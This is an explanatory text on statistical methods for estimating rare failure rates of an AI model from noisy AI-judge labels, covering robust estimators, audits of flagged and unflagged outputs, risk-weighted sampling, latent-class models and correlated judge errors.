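Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, study an assumption about where the bad observations lie. An M-estimator penalises each observation according to its distance from a candidate value, and chooses the value with the smallest total penalty. The mean, the median, Huber's estimator and Tukey's estimator are all M-estimators. Tukey's penalty stops growing beyond a certain distance, so very distant observations have no influence.

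In the paper's model, a fixed share of the observations is bad and the rest follow a bell curve. The paper proves that the median and Huber's estimator converge to the wrong value when all the bad observations lie just above the largest good one, though both stay within a bounded distance of the true centre. Tukey's estimator converges to the true centre if the bad observations move ever further away as the sample grows.

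They compared these estimators with least trimmed squares. That method takes a chosen number h of observations, picks the set of that size with the smallest spread around its own mean, and averages it. In one simulation, 20% of 400 observations lay one standard deviation above the largest good value. The biases, in standard deviations of the good data, were:

| Estimator | Spread or h known | Spread or h estimated |
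|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| Median | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| Huber | 0.415 | 0.501 |
| Tukey | 0.176 | 0.505 |
| Least trimmed squares | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Huber's and Tukey's estimators need an estimate of the spread of the good data. Klooster and Nielsen show that the usual robust estimates of spread are too large under this kind of contamination. When the spread was estimated, Tukey's estimator still had a bias of 0.386 at 6,400 observations. Valid error margins for M-estimators therefore seem to require a detailed model of the contamination.

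Least trimmed squares did best, but its theory assumes that the share of good observations is known. In the simulations, the researchers estimated that share by testing whether the remaining data looked normal, which worked well. The method's efficiency can also be very low, about 7% on clean data when it fits only half the sample.

None of this carries over to yes-or-no labels, where false flags and correct flags have the same value. Suppose an evaluator applies least trimmed squares to the 100,000 labels in the running example and allows for 510 bad ones. The labels that remain have the smallest spread when they include the fewest flags, so the method discards 510 of the 590 flags and estimates a failure rate of 80 out of 99,490, or 0.080%. This equals (q − ε)/(1 − ε), the lower end of the range for Huber's model. It is close to the true 0.1% only because nearly all the judge's mistakes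 are false flags. If the evaluator allows for 600 bad labels, the estimate is zero. A normality test cannot help the evaluator choose between these numbers, because the labels are all 0 or 1.

### Small numbers of failures

Many tests find so few failures that sampling error hides a moderate bias. With 20 failures and perfect labels, the maximum likelihood estimate of a rate has a relative standard error of 1/√20, or about 22.4%. An estimator with 80% efficiency raises this to 25%. Switching to it lowers the mean squared error only if it removes a relative bias of more than √(25² − 22.4²), or about 11%.

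In general, let N be the number of failures and e the efficiency of the robust estimator. If the estimator removes all the bias, it has the lower mean squared error when that bias exceeds

√[(1 − e) / (e × N)].

This is the same trade-off between variance and squared bias that set the crossover for constrained likelihood. The table gives the relative bias at which three levels of efficiency break even:

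| Failures | Relative standard error of the MLE | Break-even bias, 95% efficiency | 80% efficiency | 50% efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 10% | 22% | 45% |
| 20 | 22% | 5% | 11% | 22% |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3% | 5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 3.2% |

An 11% bias on 20 failures is only two or three false flags, which is a low threshold for most judges. In the running example, false flags outnumber real failures five to one. When false flags are this common, lower efficiency is rarely a good reason to reject a robust estimator, provided that it removes them.

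That condition is harder to meet, because the main robust fits do not remove false flags when estimating a single rate, and may discount real failures when fitting counts per prompt or regressions. If an estimator with 80% efficiency wrongly discards three of 20 real failures, the resulting 15% bias raises its total relative error to about 29%, compared with 22% for maximum likelihood. The evaluator would not notice the loss from the count alone, because a count of 20 already varies by four or five by chance.

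## Auditing labels and reporting the remaining uncertainty

A reviewer can usually tell which flags are false by reading the flagged outputs, but not from the labels alone. For rare failures, reading these outputs takes far less work than measuring the judge's error rates precisely, and it removes the largest source of error. Failures that the judge missed are harder to find because they are among a very large number of harmless outputs. AI judges tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. The published result should include any remaining uncertainty.

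### Checking every flag

In the running example, the judge flags 590 of 100,000 outputs, and only 90 of those are failures. A statistical correction needs a precise FPR, and measuring it with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points takes about 500,000 gold-labelled harmless outputs. Checking the 590 flagged outputs requires about 850 times fewer labels. It also shows which flags in this sample are false, so the evaluator no longer needs the FPR.

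The only remaining uncertainty is then how many failures were missed. If the TPR is between 80% and 95%, the 90 confirmed failures imply a total of 95 to 113.

Reviewers make mistakes too, but this audit gives them fewer chances to. A reviewer with an FPR of 2.7%, the minimum for Pinterest's single reviewers in policy area A, would report about 2,700 false failures in the full sample. At the same rate, the reviewer would wrongly confirm about 14 of the 500 false flags. The real number would probably be higher, because flagged outputs tend to be harder to judge.

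Checking flags takes more work as failures get rarer. With this judge, confirming 90 real failures takes 590 checks at a failure rate of 0.1%, about 5,100 at 0.01% and about 500,000 at 0.0001%. An evaluator with too many flags to check can read a random sample of them. For example, reading 200 of the 590 lets the evaluator estimate the number of real failures among them with a relative standard error of about 14%.

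### Searching the unflagged outputs

About 10 failures remain among the 99,410 unflagged outputs, a rate of about 0.01%. If the rate among unflagged outputs is p, a random audit of n of them finds no failures with probability (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). This probability drops to about 5% when np reaches 3. An audit that finds no failures therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that p is below 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

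By this rule, an audit of 30,000 unflagged outputs that finds no failures puts their failure rate below 0.01%. In the running example, an audit of this size would find three failures on average and would find none about 3% of the time. If it finds three, the 95% interval for the number of missed failures is 3 to 25, so the interval for the total number of failures in the whole sample is 93 to 115.

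Smaller audits are also useful. The table compares two-stage audits with counting failures in a random gold set of the same size:

| Outputs reviewed | Gold labels | Relative standard error | Same number of labels at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flags and 3,000 others | 3,590 | 21% | 53% |
| All flags and 10,000 others | 10,590 | 14% | 31% |
| All flags and 30,000 others | 30,590 | 11% | 18% |
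| Everything | 100,000 | 10% | 10% |

Better estimators could reduce the variance by at most 14% in this example because the gold labels were drawn at random. A two-stage audit instead starts with the flagged outputs, where most of the uncertainty lies.

The audit's upper bound assumes that the reviewer notices every failure. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label the same 80 conversations with their ordering agent. One reported defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, including 8 that both reported. Seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one person had missed, so the person who reported 9 had found at most 60% of the 15 confirmed defects. If a reviewer catches only 60% of failures, an audit of 30,000 items that finds none gives an upper bound of about 0.017% on the failure rate, instead of 0.01%.

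False alarms by the reviewer matter even more. An FPR of 0.01% would produce three false failures in 30,000 outputs, as many as the real ones. Each false failure counts as 3.3 when the evaluator scales the audit up to all the unflagged outputs. It is therefore essential that an expert recheck every reported failure, which takes little time because there are few of them.

### Sampling by risk score

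Nearly all the outputs labelled in a random audit are harmless. If another classifier can give each unflagged output a risk score, the evaluator can review more of the risky ones and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

Suppose the riskiest 2,000 unflagged outputs contain 8 of the 10 missed failures. The evaluator reviews all 2,000 and a random 3,000 of the other 97,410. Including the 590 flagged outputs, this takes 5,590 gold labels and gives a relative standard error of 13%. Without the risk score, the same precision would take about 14,200 labels.

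Each output in the low-risk sample now represents about 32 outputs. If the reviewer mistakes one harmless output there for a failure, the estimate rises from about 100 failures to 132, a change of two and a half standard errors. The same mistake among the riskiest 2,000 outputs adds only one failure to the estimate. One wrong gold label can undo the gain from the score, so the evaluator should send the most heavily weighted failures to several experts.

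The score also barely improves the worst-case guarantee. If the 3,000 audited low-risk outputs contain no failures, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate among the rest, or about 97 missed failures. Ruling those out takes as many labels as before, unless the evaluator has independent evidence that the score works.

A poor score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, provided that every output has some chance of being selected. Dobi and colleagues ensure this by adding a small constant to each score. In a simulation, they made the score progressively worse at separating violations from harmless items. The bias stayed below 0.3%, while the confidence interval widened by 27% and then 63%. This loss of precision was detectable from the number of violations in the sample, as their share fell from 1.9% to 0.8%, but not from the effective sample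 size, which hardly changed.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines the two approaches. The method divides the data into groups, which limits the damage from a badly calibrated score, and then samples by risk within each group.

### Estimating error rates without gold labels

Several judges can label the same outputs at little cost. Dawid and Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate each labeller's error rates from the pattern of agreement alone. Their model is a latent-class model, meaning that the true class of each item is an unobserved variable. The probability of a particular set of votes is

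θ × (product over judges of the chance of each vote, given a failure) + (1 − θ) × (product over judges of the chance of each vote, given a harmless output).

Judge j flags a failure with probability TPR_j and a harmless output with probability FPR_j. Multiplying these probabilities across judges assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent given the true class.

The usual method for finding the MLE, the EM algorithm, alternates between two calculations:

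1. Using the current error rates and θ, compute the probability that each output is a failure, given its votes.
2. Using those probabilities as weights, re-estimate θ and each judge's TPR and FPR.

It repeats them until the numbers stop changing. With three judges like the one in the running example, an output flagged by two of them has a 76% chance of being a failure, while an output flagged by only one has a 0.2% chance.

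Three judges can vote in eight ways, which gives seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns: θ, three TPRs and three FPRs. Two judges give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns, which is too few without gold labels or other assumptions. The evaluator must also assume that the judges flag a larger share of failures than of harmless outputs, because otherwise the model fits equally well with the two classes swapped.

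If the mistakes really are independent, three judges nearly solve the problem of rare failures. The middle columns below show the expected votes on 100,000 outputs. In the last two columns, each judge has the same TPR and FPR as before, but a fifth of its false flags fall on harmless outputs that all three judges flag:

| Judges that flag the output | Outputs, independent mistakes | Of which failures | Outputs, some shared mistakes | Of which failures |
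|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 73 | 73 | 173 | 73 |
| Two | 32 | 24 | 29 | 24 |
| One | 1,486 | 3 | 1,192 | 3 |
| None | 98,409 | 0.1 | 98,606 | 0.1 |

The Dawid–Skene model recovers the true failure rate of 0.10% from the votes with independent mistakes, but estimates 0.20% from the votes with shared mistakes. In the second case it also overestimates the judges' accuracy, giving a TPR of 96% instead of 90% and an FPR of 0.4% instead of 0.5%. The model treats unanimous flags as near-certain failures, but 100 of the 173 unanimous flags are false.

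No test on the votes can reveal the problem, because the wrong estimates reproduce every vote frequency exactly. More generally, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if the judges' errors can depend on each other in any way, the votes are compatible with every failure rate from 0% to 100%, however many judges there are. This range stays the same even if we assume that failures receive at least as many flags as harmless outputs.

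### How often judges share mistakes

Recent studies find strong correlations between the errors of AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were correct only 90.9% of the time. The best single judge was right on 71.8% of questions. The majority vote was right on 72.0%, compared with about 94% predicted for independent judges. The Dawid–Skene model and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of that gap.

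Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, because the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed.

Stronger models have the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. The three were 91% to 93% accurate on a general benchmark, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a safety benchmark, they averaged 71% accuracy, and their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

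*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar pattern for product data, where judges' errors correlate at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Asking the same judge repeatedly adds even less information. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open models to check each answer ten times.

A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ between k judges into an equivalent number of independent ones, k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]:

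| Study | Judges | Average correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 open models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 frontier models, general benchmark | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 frontier models, safety benchmark | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
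| Zhang and Martinez | 1 model asked 10 times | 0.50 to 0.93 | 1.1 to 1.8 |

In the three-judge example above, the correlation between false flags is only 0.20, yet the estimated failure rate is twice the true rate. At a correlation of 0.56, the estimate would be about 0.38%. But the published correlations come from benchmarks on which judges often err, so they may not apply to false flags on ordinary outputs.

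Zhang and Martinez also tested the latent-class model on 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. The version that assumes independence underestimated the judge's total error rate every time, and its 95% interval for the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts never contained the value from human labels. A judge that repeats its mistakes gives nearly all yeses or all noes, and the model treats this consistency as evidence of accuracy.

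Adding a parameter for the correlation between repeated answers, which requires at least five answers per item, raised the coverage of that interval from 0% to 90% on the easier dataset. On the harder one, coverage reached only 57%, mostly because some judges were no better than chance. Where the judge was better than chance, human labels for 10% of the items cut the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 12 to 3 percentage points. This result somewhat overstates the benefit, since the labelled items were chosen to have nearly the same share of correct answers as the full sample.

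Other extensions need their own assumptions. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) assumes that mistakes are independent among items with similar features, such as length and writing style. The method can therefore handle a shared weakness on long texts, for example, but not one that the features don't capture.

Shared mistakes also affect which outputs to audit. Evaluators often send outputs to a human when the judges disagree. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that a common measure of disagreement is zero for any unanimous panel, right or wrong. In the three-judge example, reviewing only split votes would miss all 100 shared false flags. An audit should therefore include unanimous flags and a sample of unanimous passes.

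Likewise, a risk score from a model similar to the judge may give low scores to the failures that the judge missed. A different kind of model may do better, because Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and smaller open ones.

### A combined sensitivity report

An evaluator who cannot do a full audit can still show how much the result depends on the judge by reporting the maximum likelihood estimate, a robust estimate from the same model, and the range of corrected estimates over plausible values of the judge's false positive rate.

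Suppose the 100,000 outputs come from 1,000 prompts with 100 answers each. The evaluator fits a single flag rate to all prompts and has 10,000 gold labels on outputs from other prompts. Those labels include 50 false flags, so the judge's average FPR is probably between 0.37% and 0.66%. The table shows the report for independent false flags and for 500 false flags concentrated on five prompts, with the TPR fixed at 90%:

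| Quantity | Flags spread over many prompts | 500 flags on five prompts |
|---|---|---|
| MLE of the flag rate | 0.59% | 0.59% |
| Robust estimate of the flag rate | 0.59% | 0.09% |
| Failure rate corrected with an FPR of 0.5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Range over plausible FPRs | 0 to 0.24% | 0 to about 0.6% |

The range is wider in the last column because, when mistakes are clustered, the FPR on these prompts could be far from the judge's average.

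A gap between the MLE and the robust estimate shows that some prompts do not fit the assumption of a single rate, but it does not show whether their flags are errors or real failures. The report should therefore list the prompts that the robust fit gave less weight, so that someone can read a few answers from each.

Agreement between the two estimates is not evidence that the labels are right. When the flags are spread over many prompts, the estimates are identical even though five sixths of the flags are false. Only the range of estimates across plausible false positive rates shows this problem. Fiedler similarly advises that when judges are weak, it is often better to treat every estimate with more caution than to switch estimators.

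With several judges, the evaluator can compute a range for each one. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show that if a judge's TPR is at least a and its FPR is at most f, then

(apparent rate − f) / (1 − f) ≤ θ ≤ apparent rate / a.

These limits hold however the judges' errors depend on one another, and the true rate must lie inside every judge's range. If two ranges do not overlap, at least one assumed error rate is wrong. For example, if the judge in the running example has a TPR of at least 80%, the failure rate is at most 0.74%. If another judge flags 1% of the same outputs and has an FPR of at most 0.2%, the failure rate is at least 0.80%, so the two assumptions cannot both be correct.

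The most useful number for a decision may be the FPR at which the conclusion changes. If the developer's limit is a failure rate of 0.2%, the model in the running example passes only if the judge's FPR is above 0.41%. The gold labels are consistent with an FPR on either side of that value. Once the evaluator has read the 590 flags and confirmed 90 failures, the failure rate in this sample can exceed the limit only if the judge missed more than half of all failures.
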